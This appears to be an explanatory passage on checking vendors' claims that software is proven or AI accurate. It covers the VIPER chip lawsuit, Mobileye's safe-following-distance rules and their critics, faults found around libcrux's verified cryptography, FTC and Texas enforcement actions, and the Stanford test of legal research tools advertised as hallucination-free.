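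Brock and Hunt's employer, Computational Logic, was developing a rival proven microprocessor, so it had an interest in the outcome. But VIPER's designers largely agreed with the criticism. Cullyer wrote "agreed" repeatedly in the margins of a draft. In a foreword to the report, the project leader, John Kershaw, acknowledged that the proof was incomplete and that, strictly speaking, nobody can claim a "proof" of a physical device. He was still confident in the design because of careful informal argument, simulation and tests of actual chips. RSRE had also replaced the simulation method with a new analysis tool. The tool confirmed the low-level design of a later version, except for some error-checking circuits that had too many inputs for it to handle.

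#### Charter's lawsuit

By then VIPER was a commercial product, and the Ministry had licensed parts of the technology to Charter Technologies, a small English company. According to a Computer Weekly article reposted in Windley's *VIPER info from COMP.RISKS* (1990), an Australian company building railway-crossing controls with VIPER threatened in July 1990 to sue for misrepresentation. Charter said it hadn't seen Cohn's critical report of May 1988 until mid-1989. The Ministry called the dispute "a matter of interpretation of the words" and said it knew of no VIPER chip that had failed.

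Charter took the Ministry to the High Court in January 1991. One of its complaints was that the Ministry had misrepresented VIPER by saying that its design was proven. The Ministry contested this, but Charter went into liquidation before the case could be heard, so no judge ruled on it. VIPER was also hard to sell because it was too slow for many uses and engineers preferred familiar processors, even when they knew of bugs in them.

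As MacKenzie explains, the court would have had to decide what counts as a mathematical proof. Brock, Hunt and Cohn used the term for a complete sequence of steps, each following from earlier ones by fixed rules. After the suit ended, Martyn Thomas, who headed the software company Praxis, objected that most of mathematics would fail this test, and that arguments good enough for mathematicians were good enough for him. He was right about mathematics, but his definition would have helped the Ministry only if the lower links in VIPER's chain had convinced the experts who reviewed them.

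In April 1991 the Ministry made the distinction official in a standard for safety-critical software, where it separated "formal proof" from "rigorous argument" and stated a preference for formal proof.

Nobody had found a bug in the chips. Charter complained, in effect, that it had paid to sell a proven chip but the chip had only been carefully checked. The difference matters to an auditor even if the product works, because an auditor's opinion rests on the evidence. In *Proof and the computer*, MacKenzie (1996) warned that commercial and regulatory pressures tempt people to claim certainty, and argued that they should resist.

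### Mobileye's Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

The driver-assistance company Mobileye wanted a safety guarantee that didn't depend on billions of miles of test driving. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) proposed a set of rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) and proved what follows if a car obeys them.

They guarantee that the car will never cause a crash. It could still be in one, because a car in the middle lane of a busy highway can't stop other cars from driving into it. To define "cause", they turned the legal duty to take reasonable care into formulas for five common-sense rules, such as "Do not hit someone from behind."

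#### The minimum following distance

For two cars in the same lane, the rear car must keep at least this distance:

d = vr × t + ½ × a × t² + (vr + a × t)² / 2b − vf² / 2B

- vr and vf are the speeds of the rear and front cars.
- t is the time the rear car takes to respond.
- a is the most the rear car might accelerate during that time.
- b is the least braking the rear car will achieve after that.
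- B is the hardest the front car will brake.

The first three terms add up to the rear car's worst-case stopping distance. The last is the distance the front car covers while it stops. If the result is negative, the minimum distance is zero.

Suppose both cars travel at 20 meters per second. The rear car takes half a second to respond, during which it might accelerate at 2 meters per second squared, and then brakes at 6 or more. The front car brakes at 8 at most. The formula gives 10 + 0.25 + 36.75 − 25 = 22 meters.

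If the gap falls below the minimum, the rear car must, after its response time, brake at b or harder until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. The proof is by induction. The rear car starts with a safe gap. Each time the gap becomes unsafe, the required braking prevents a crash until the danger ends, so the next stretch of driving also starts safely. This argument can be repeated for a drive of any length. The paper also extends the approach to lane changes, junctions and pedestrians, and argues that there would be no crashes if every road user followed the rules and met the assumptions.

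#### Ice, brakes and sensors

*Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) examined how real road conditions affect the formula. It found serious problems, even though Weast worked for Intel, which owned Mobileye and funded the research.

The rear car may not brake as hard as the formula assumes. If a wet patch reduces b from 6 to 4, the required distance in the example rises from 22 meters to about 40. A car that had kept only 22 meters would hit the stopped car in front at about 27 mph. Hills, curves and overheated brakes can have a similar effect. The two cars' grip may also differ, for example if the front car brakes on a cleared strip of road while the rear car is on ice.

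The front car may also brake harder than assumed. If it brakes at 10 instead of 8, the rear car needs 27 meters. Most cars can't brake that hard, but some have better tires or brakes than the factory fitted. A boulder that falls onto the road could stop the front car faster than any brakes.

The sensors are another source of doubt. The formula needs the speeds of both cars, and the car also has to measure the gap between them. Any series of measurements could be badly wrong, even if the chance is tiny.

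Koopman and colleagues also found that the formula itself can miss a collision, because it compares where the two cars stop and they could collide before then. Suppose the front car can brake at only 4 m/s² and the rear car brakes at 8 m/s², with everything else as before. The formula gives 10 + 0.25 + 27.6 − 50, which is negative, so the minimum distance is zero. But the rear car gains 0.75 meters while it responds and another 1.1 meters before it slows to the front car's speed, so it needs to start almost 2 meters behind. Mobileye's proof excludes this case by assuming that B is larger than b. Koopman and colleagues proposed an extra calculation to cover it.

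They then worked out the safe distance at 25 meters per second (56 mph) for different road conditions. The table gives braking in units of g, the acceleration due to gravity, and distances in meters:

| Least braking by the rear car | Front car brakes at up to 0.5 g | Front car brakes at up to 1 g | No limit on the front car's braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 g | 8.8 | 40.5 | 72.4 |
| 0.4 g | 38.4 | 70.3 | 102.2 |
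| 0.05 g, as on ice | 663.5 | 695.3 | 727.2 |

A car that always kept 727 meters away would be safe but useless, and making it useful by assuming a dry road would leave it unsafe on ice.

Koopman and colleagues suggest dividing road conditions into many small categories, such as flat dry pavement or steep icy hills, with a proof for each. The car would use weather data, maps and its own sensors to judge which category it was in. This keeps the proofs useful, but the car is safe only if it has picked the right category, and there is still some probability that it has picked the wrong one.

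#### The defense and IEEE 2846

Mobileye had anticipated part of this criticism. Its paper states that the proof fails if the front car brakes harder than B, and that a very large B would stop traffic from flowing. The company wanted regulators to set the values, with different ones for rain, ice and snow. For sensor errors, it proposed a statistical argument based on independent sensing systems and a test on about 100,000 hours of recorded driving.

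*Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022) defends the approach by arguing that a method can't be faulted merely for making assumptions, since nobody can ensure future safety without assuming something about how other vehicles behave. The advantage of RSS is that it replaces a question about the future with a condition the car can check now.

This is a good answer to anyone who wants an unconditional guarantee, but it doesn't settle which assumptions are reasonable, and that choice affects who gets blamed for a crash. If a manufacturer set B at 6 instead of 8, the required gap in the first example would shrink from 22 meters to less than 14. Its cars could follow more closely, and when one hit a car that had braked at 7, the manufacturer could say that its car had obeyed every rule. Someone other than the manufacturer should therefore choose or review the numbers.

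IEEE 2846, an industry standard from 2022, addresses this problem. Weast chaired the group that wrote it, and Intel offered RSS as a starting point. The standard lists the kinds of assumptions that a safety model for automated driving has to consider, such as how hard the vehicle ahead may brake. Companies choose the values for these assumptions and don't have to use Mobileye's formula. An assessor can use the standard to check whether a company has overlooked an assumption, but still has to judge the company's numbers.

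### The libcrux cryptographic library

Cryspen, which specializes in verified cryptography, makes libcrux, a collection of code for encrypting messages and signing data. Symbolic Software's *On the Promises of ‘High-Assurance’ Cryptography* objects to marketing that described libcrux as formally verified and offered "the highest level of assurance". Symbolic Software is run by the critic, Nadim Kobeissi, and its publications call Cryspen "CE Labs".

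Symbolic Software sells cryptographic audits and has written its own version of Kyber, the encryption scheme behind the ML-KEM standard. Libcrux also implements that standard, so Symbolic Software is at least partly a competitor. But its reports identify the exact lines of code and give examples that anyone can check.

#### Faults outside the proofs

In November 2025, the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda reported that libcrux produced different keys from the same starting value on two kinds of computer. The cause was unproved backup code for processors that lack certain instructions. Cryspen fixed the code but, according to Symbolic Software, published no warning of its own. An outside developer filed the only security advisory.

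In February 2026 Symbolic Software reported more faults in libcrux and a related library, hpke-rs. One was a missing check that lets an attacker force two parties to use a predictable secret. Another was a message counter that resets to zero after about 4.3 billion messages, so the software reuses numbers that it must use only once. This reuse can let an attacker read or forge messages.

A week later, Cryspen's chief research scientist replied in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan, 2026). He wrote that the company had always explained to customers what it verifies and what it assumes, and that its code repositories record which parts have proofs. He acknowledged two of the recent bugs, both in unproved code, and said that nobody had yet found a bug in the verified code. He also wrote that over nine years, the developers of HACL*, an older verified library, had twice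 found errors in their specifications, but that most bugs were in small pieces of unproved code that connected the library to particular platforms.

Most faults found in tests of verified distributed systems were also next to the proved code. Bhargavan was right that such faults don't refute the proofs. But in the same post he announced that Cryspen had begun revising its website and documentation to describe the guarantees more precisely, which suggests that the earlier descriptions hadn't been clear enough.

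#### Faults inside the specifications

Symbolic Software took his remark about the verified code as an invitation. Its *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* describes two errors in the specification of ML-KEM and one in a proof.

The first is easy to check by hand. ML-KEM shortens numbers to save space and later restores them approximately. To restore a number y that was shortened to d bits, the standard uses this formula and rounds down:

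(3329 × y + 2^(d−1)) / 2^d

Libcrux's specification added 1,664 instead of 2^(d−1). With d = 4 and y = 0, the specification gives 1,664/16 = 104, but the correct calculation is 8/16, which rounds down to 0.

The second error was a missing step in the specification of encryption. The third was in a proof, which used the false supporting statement that certain 12-bit numbers fit into a single bit. A 12-bit number can be as large as 4,095, but a single bit holds only 0 or 1.

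In both specification errors the running code was correct, so the errors didn't harm users. The code and the specification gave different answers, so a sound checker would have rejected a proof that they matched. Symbolic Software's argument that finished proofs would have shown the code to be correct against the wrong definition is therefore not quite right. The errors survived because nobody had completed the proof check. By default, the build process accepted the relevant modules without checking their proofs.

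The criticism that Cryspen overstated what it had verified is more serious than the errors themselves. For the module with the false statement, the project's status table listed correctness as verified, while a note in the file described a weaker check. Bhargavan wrote that every change must pass verification again before it enters the code, but Symbolic Software found no automated process that turned on the full check for the slow modules. If none existed, a customer who relied on the status table would have trusted a proof that the computer had never checked.

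#### Thirteen vulnerabilities and a comparison with Amazon

*Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026, last revised in June) brings the findings together and describes thirteen vulnerabilities, nine in unproved code and four in specifications and proofs. One of the nine caused real decryption failures in the messaging app Signal's protection against future quantum computers. The fourth fault in the specifications and proofs is a wrong description of multiplication, which undermines the proofs for a fast version of the signature code.

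Nine of the thirteen therefore show that Cryspen's proofs covered less than a customer might have thought, not that verification failed. The other four are faults in the evidence, which an auditor should take seriously even where the code works.

Kobeissi also compared libcrux with the verified parts of Amazon's cryptographic library and found the same types of failure in both. The projects differed in how they documented the limits of their proofs, whether they ran the proofs automatically and how clearly they described what was covered. The comparison makes the libcrux case less damaging to formal verification as a method, because every verified product has limits on what its proofs cover, and developers can manage those limits well.

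Kobeissi's follow-up, *Verification Facade* (2026), presents five examples of insecure code that passed its tests and went through Cryspen's translation tool without a warning. He built them deliberately, as researchers did with the backdoors they hid from neural network verifiers, so they show what a dishonest supplier could do, not what Cryspen did.

### What an auditor should ask for

Vendors should publish a verification boundary that lists their proofs and assumptions. The proof tool should generate this list, because a table updated by hand can be wrong, as libcrux's was. The list should also name the level of the proof. In 1989, VIPER could have been accurately described as "verified from the top level to the major-state level", and a buyer could then have asked about the other two levels.

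Specifications should be open to review. Outsiders could find the gaps in VIPER and libcrux because VIPER's designers put their design in the public domain and libcrux's code is open source. If possible, the specification should also be a program that people can run. Cryspen could then have tested it on published examples with known answers, and restoring a zero would have exposed the wrong constant. A specification for driving rules includes the numbers, so the manufacturer should publish its values for braking and response time along with the formula.

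The vendor should rerun the proofs on each release, and the auditor should see a log for the exact version on sale, with a list of any modules that the checker skipped. Developers are most tempted to skip slow proofs, so a short log that ends in "success" isn't enough. If the full check takes too long to run after every change, the vendor can run it overnight and hold back a release until it passes.

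A buyer can also have the contract state the exact property that was proved, the assumptions behind it, and the version it applies to. If Charter's contract had named the steps in VIPER's verification that RSRE had proved, a court would have had much less need to define "proof".

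## Enforcement and independent tests of AI accuracy claims

Advertising law covers every claim a vendor publishes, while a contract protects only the buyer who signs it. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a ban on unfair and deceptive business practices, and state attorneys general enforce similar state laws. Both have brought cases over companies' claims about the accuracy of their AI products.

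### Evidence before the advertisement

An FTC policy statement adopted in the 1980s requires a company to have a "reasonable basis" for an objective claim before publishing it. "Our pump never gives more than 10 units at once" is an objective claim and needs evidence, while "our pump is a pleasure to use" is an opinion. The rule also covers claims that a reasonable reader would take an advertisement to imply.

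If an advertisement doesn't mention any evidence, the amount of evidence the company needs depends on the product, the harm a false claim could do, the benefit of a true one, the cost of getting evidence and what experts in the field consider reasonable. Claims about safety features need "competent and reliable scientific evidence", according to the FTC's *Notice of Penalty Offenses Concerning Substantiation of Product Claims*.

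If an advertisement mentions evidence, the company must have at least the evidence it advertises. The FTC's examples of such wording are "tests prove", "doctors recommend" and "studies show". A company that writes "tests prove" needs tests, even if weaker evidence would have been enough for the same claim without those words.

Evidence obtained after a claim is advertised doesn't excuse the vendor. If a vendor advertises a proof in March but doesn't complete it until June, the advertisement breaks the rule even if the software was correct all along. The FTC can consider the later proof when it decides whether to bring a case.

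### What "mathematically guaranteed" would need

The policy statement doesn't discuss the word "guaranteed", which by itself may only mean that the seller will refund the price. "Proven" and "mathematically guaranteed" are closer to "tests prove", because a vendor who uses them is claiming to have a particular kind of evidence. By the same logic, the vendor would need an actual proof, not just good test results.

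The proof would also have to cover what buyers reasonably think it covers. Suppose a vendor advertises a mortgage assistant as "mathematically guaranteed to follow your lending policy". A bank would expect its customers never to get an answer that contradicts the policy. A proof engine supports only part of that claim if language models translate the policy and the conversation. The vendor could limit the claim to the proof engine's step, or it could advertise a measured accuracy for the whole product, as Amazon does with "up to 99%", and drop the word "guaranteed".

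A narrow claim, for example that a pump "never gives more than 10 units at once", is easier to support, but the manufacturer would still need evidence that the pump it sells matches the proof.

There is little guidance on how much evidence an AI claim needs. The law firm Crowell & Moring says in *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* (2025) that the standards are still developing but will probably require information about how a company trained and tested its model.

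### Fewer than one severe error in 100,000

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that summarizes hospital patients' conditions and treatment for staff. At least four major Texas hospitals used the software, which the company advertised as having a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one per 100,000. The company had announced more than 5.4 million summaries across its customers, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*. At the advertised rate, fewer than 54 in 5.4 million summaries would contain a severe hallucination.

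In September 2024 the Texas Attorney General announced a settlement with Pieces over deceptive claims about accuracy. Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI* reports that the state found the advertised error rate "likely inaccurate" and said that advertising it may have violated Texas consumer protection law. If Pieces advertises such figures again, it must disclose what they mean or have an independent auditor substantiate them. It must also tell customers about known risks. The agreement lasts five years and includes no payment. Manatt's *Texas Attorney General Settles Deceptive Marketing Allegations Against Health Care AI Company* points out that the case shows states can act without new AI laws.

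Pieces denied wrongdoing and told the HIPAA Journal that it had stated its rate accurately. The case ended in a settlement, so no court decided whether the figure was right.

The figure depends heavily on how the company counts errors. Pieces told Healthcare Dive that its system picks summaries at random, a second AI flags any that may contain a severe error, and a doctor reviews the flagged ones. If doctors see only flagged summaries, the count leaves out every error the second AI misses. If the true rate were five in 100,000 and the second AI caught one error in five, the measured rate would be one in 100,000.

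An auditor could avoid this problem by having doctors review a random sample that includes unflagged summaries. But by the 3/p rule, the doctors would have to review about 300,000 summaries and find no severe errors to show with 95% confidence that the severe error rate is below one in 100,000. At five minutes per summary, that would take 25,000 hours, or more than 12 years for one full-time doctor.

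### Three FTC cases

| Product | Claim | What the FTC alleged | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolv's security scanners | They detect all weapons | They missed weapons, including a seven-inch knife | No unsupported claims; some schools may cancel their contracts |
| IntelliVision's facial recognition | It has zero gender or racial bias | The company lacked evidence | No claims about accuracy or bias without reliable testing |
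| Workado's detector of AI-written text | It is over 98% accurate | It was about 53% accurate on nonacademic text | No claims about effectiveness without reliable evidence |

#### Evolv

More than 800 schools in 40 states had Evolv's scanners, according to the FTC. In October 2022 a scanner reportedly failed to detect a knife that somebody then used to stab a student. School officials made the system more sensitive, and the false alarm rate reached 50%. Evolv later introduced a setting meant to detect more knives, but said it would still miss some and cause more false alarms.

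The claim to detect "all weapons" covers every case, like the claims proofs support, so a single missed knife disproves it. A school also needs to know the false alarm rate, because a scanner that sounded an alarm for every student would detect all weapons.

#### IntelliVision

The FTC alleged that IntelliVision had no support for its claim of zero bias. It also said the company had trained its software on images of about 100,000 people and computer-generated variants of those images, rather than on millions of faces as advertised.

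No test could show that bias is exactly zero, because a small difference between groups could exist even if the system made no errors in the test. The FTC didn't have to raise this point because the company lacked adequate evidence of any kind.

The FTC's order against IntelliVision, now final, requires "competent and reliable testing" to support claims about accuracy or bias. A proof isn't a test, so IntelliVision would still need test results even if it had proved something about its software.

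#### Workado

Workado's order instead requires "competent and reliable evidence", which could include a proof. In the FTC's announcement, an official said the product "did no better than a coin toss". The FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025) explains that the 98% figure was wrong for the company's customers because the model had learned to classify academic writing, while customers mostly gave it marketing text. A hospital has the same problem when its new patients differ from the ones it used for calibration.

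Under the final order, Workado must keep the evidence for its claims, notify customers by email and file compliance reports with the FTC. The proposed terms also required it to describe that evidence on its website within a day of making a claim. A similar rule for vendors of mathematically proven software would help buyers compare the theorem with the advertisement.

### Claims about AI that wasn't there

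In some cases the company didn't have the technology it advertised. In March 2024 the SEC settled with two investment advisers (SEC, 2024). Delphia had said that its AI used clients' data to predict which companies were "about to make it big", but it had no such capability. Global Predictions had falsely called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor", and according to Thomson Reuters, it couldn't produce documents to support that claim. Delphia paid a penalty of $225,000 and Global Predictions paid $175,000, without admitting or denying the findings.

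In August 2026 the FTC (2026) finalized orders against Cox Media Group and two other firms, which will pay a total of $930,000. It had accused them of deceiving customers about an AI-powered marketing service called "Active Listening".

A vendor that advertised formal verification without any proof would be a similarly simple case. It is harder to judge a vendor that has a real proof covering less than its advertisement suggests. The VIPER lawsuit raised this issue but ended before a judge could rule on it.

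In July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement warning that companies may deceive consumers if they "alter or steer" a model's outputs to comply with state AI laws, according to Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly*. Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026) disputes the idea, comparing it to the agency's 1978 attempt to limit television advertising of sugary foods to children, after which Congress reduced the agency's powers. If the FTC adopts the statement, a vendor whose software rewrites answers to satisfy a state AI law may need to tell users that it does so.

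### Legal research tools "free of hallucinations"

Researchers can also test a vendor's claims without waiting for a regulator. The best-known example concerns AI tools that answer lawyers' questions. These tools use retrieval-augmented generation, in which the software searches a database for relevant documents and a language model uses them to write an answer.

In 2023 and 2024, vendors said this largely solved the problem of invented information. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". Casetext, which Thomson Reuters later bought, said its assistant "does not make up facts".

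Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested three of these tools on 202 questions:

- 80 were general questions, including some from bar exam preparation.
- 70 depended on a place or time, such as questions about overturned decisions.
- 22 contained a false assumption about the law.
- 30 asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion.

The team, most of whom worked at Stanford, registered the questions publicly before the test, so they couldn't select ones that the tools got wrong. They graded the answers by hand. Another person graded 48 of the answers without seeing the first grades and agreed with them 85% of the time.

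They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that didn't support it. An answer was incomplete if the tool refused to answer or gave no sources for its main points.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, leaving out incomplete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
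| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | 46% |

Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated equally often overall, but Ask Practical Law AI matched Lexis+ AI mainly because it gave so few complete answers. All three legal tools hallucinated less often than GPT-4, a general-purpose model that had no access to a legal database in the test.

The errors were often hard to notice. When asked for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, Lexis+ AI cited a real case that another judge had decided. The citation was "hallucination-free" in the narrow sense that it linked to a real document, but the answer was false. In another example, Westlaw's tool generated the impossible claim that a Nebraska court had reversed the US Supreme Court on a question of federal law.

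#### The vendors' objections

Thomson Reuters first objected that the researchers had tested the wrong product. A spokesperson said in Law360's *Nearly 1 In 5 Queries Cause Legal AI Tools To Hallucinate* that Ask Practical Law AI wasn't meant for this kind of research, but Westlaw's tool was. The objection was reasonable, but the company had refused the researchers access to Westlaw's tool three times. It gave them access after they published their first results, and Westlaw's tool had the highest hallucination rate of the three tools.

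Thomson Reuters then said that the Westlaw tool was about 90% accurate in the company's own tests. According to Artificial Lawyer's *Thomson Reuters Contradicts Stanford GenAI Study* (2024), the tests used hundreds of real research questions, and two lawyers graded each answer.

The gap between 90% and 42% is too large to be due to chance, because with 202 questions the margin of error is only about seven percentage points. But both figures could be correct for different questions and grading rules. Magesh and colleagues chose difficult questions and acknowledge that their results don't estimate how often the tools fail in everyday use. They also didn't count incomplete answers as accurate. Their results still refute a claim that a tool never makes up facts.

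LexisNexis replied that its promise was "not perfection, but that all linked legal citations are hallucination-free", and added that no generative AI tool could be 100% accurate. The promise covers only the linked citations, which is the narrow meaning that the fictional judge exposes. A lawyer could easily read it as a promise that the cited cases support the answer.

#### Later tests

The 2024 rates are now mainly of historical interest, because the vendors have changed their products and language models have greatly improved. LexisNexis had already released a second version of its tool by the time it replied. Magesh and colleagues published a peer-reviewed version of the study in 2025 with the same main results.

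In October 2025, Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025) compared four newer products with lawyers on 200 US legal research questions. The products were ChatGPT and three specialized tools: Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage. All four scored within four points of each other, according to LawNext (2025), and did at least as well as the lawyers. Alexi reported through Business Wire that it scored 80% for accuracy and the lawyers 71%. That is a strong reason to use such tools, but 80% accuracy is far from a guarantee.

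The test didn't show whether the products from the 2024 study had improved. *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* notes that all the market leaders were missing. At least one major vendor took part but didn't want its results published, according to Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025). If vendors can withdraw after seeing their scores, the published results will look better than the market as a whole. A buyer should ask whether the vendor agreed to publication before the test.

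### How a dispute over a proof would differ

These cases mostly concern measured accuracy or whether a product existed, so they show how authorities check a promise but not how they would judge a proof. In the Workado case, the FTC could compare the advertised 98% with a test result of 53%. Comparing two numbers may not settle a dispute over a proof. A product sold as proven can have a real fault even if the proof is valid, because the fault can be outside the proved part. A vendor can give this reply when someone finds a fault, as Cryspen did with libcrux.

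The FTC would then have to decide what the advertisement led customers to believe. Its policy statement allows it to use expert testimony and consumer surveys to learn what evidence buyers expect. For the mortgage assistant, it could ask bank compliance officers what they think "mathematically guaranteed to follow your lending policy" covers. If most of them think it covers the final answer the customer receives, a valid proof about the proof engine wouldn't be enough to support the claim.

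A competitor might also bring such a case. Magesh and colleagues point out that companies can sue over false advertising under the federal Lanham Act. A rival that makes verified software would be better than most customers at reading the specification and finding what it leaves out.
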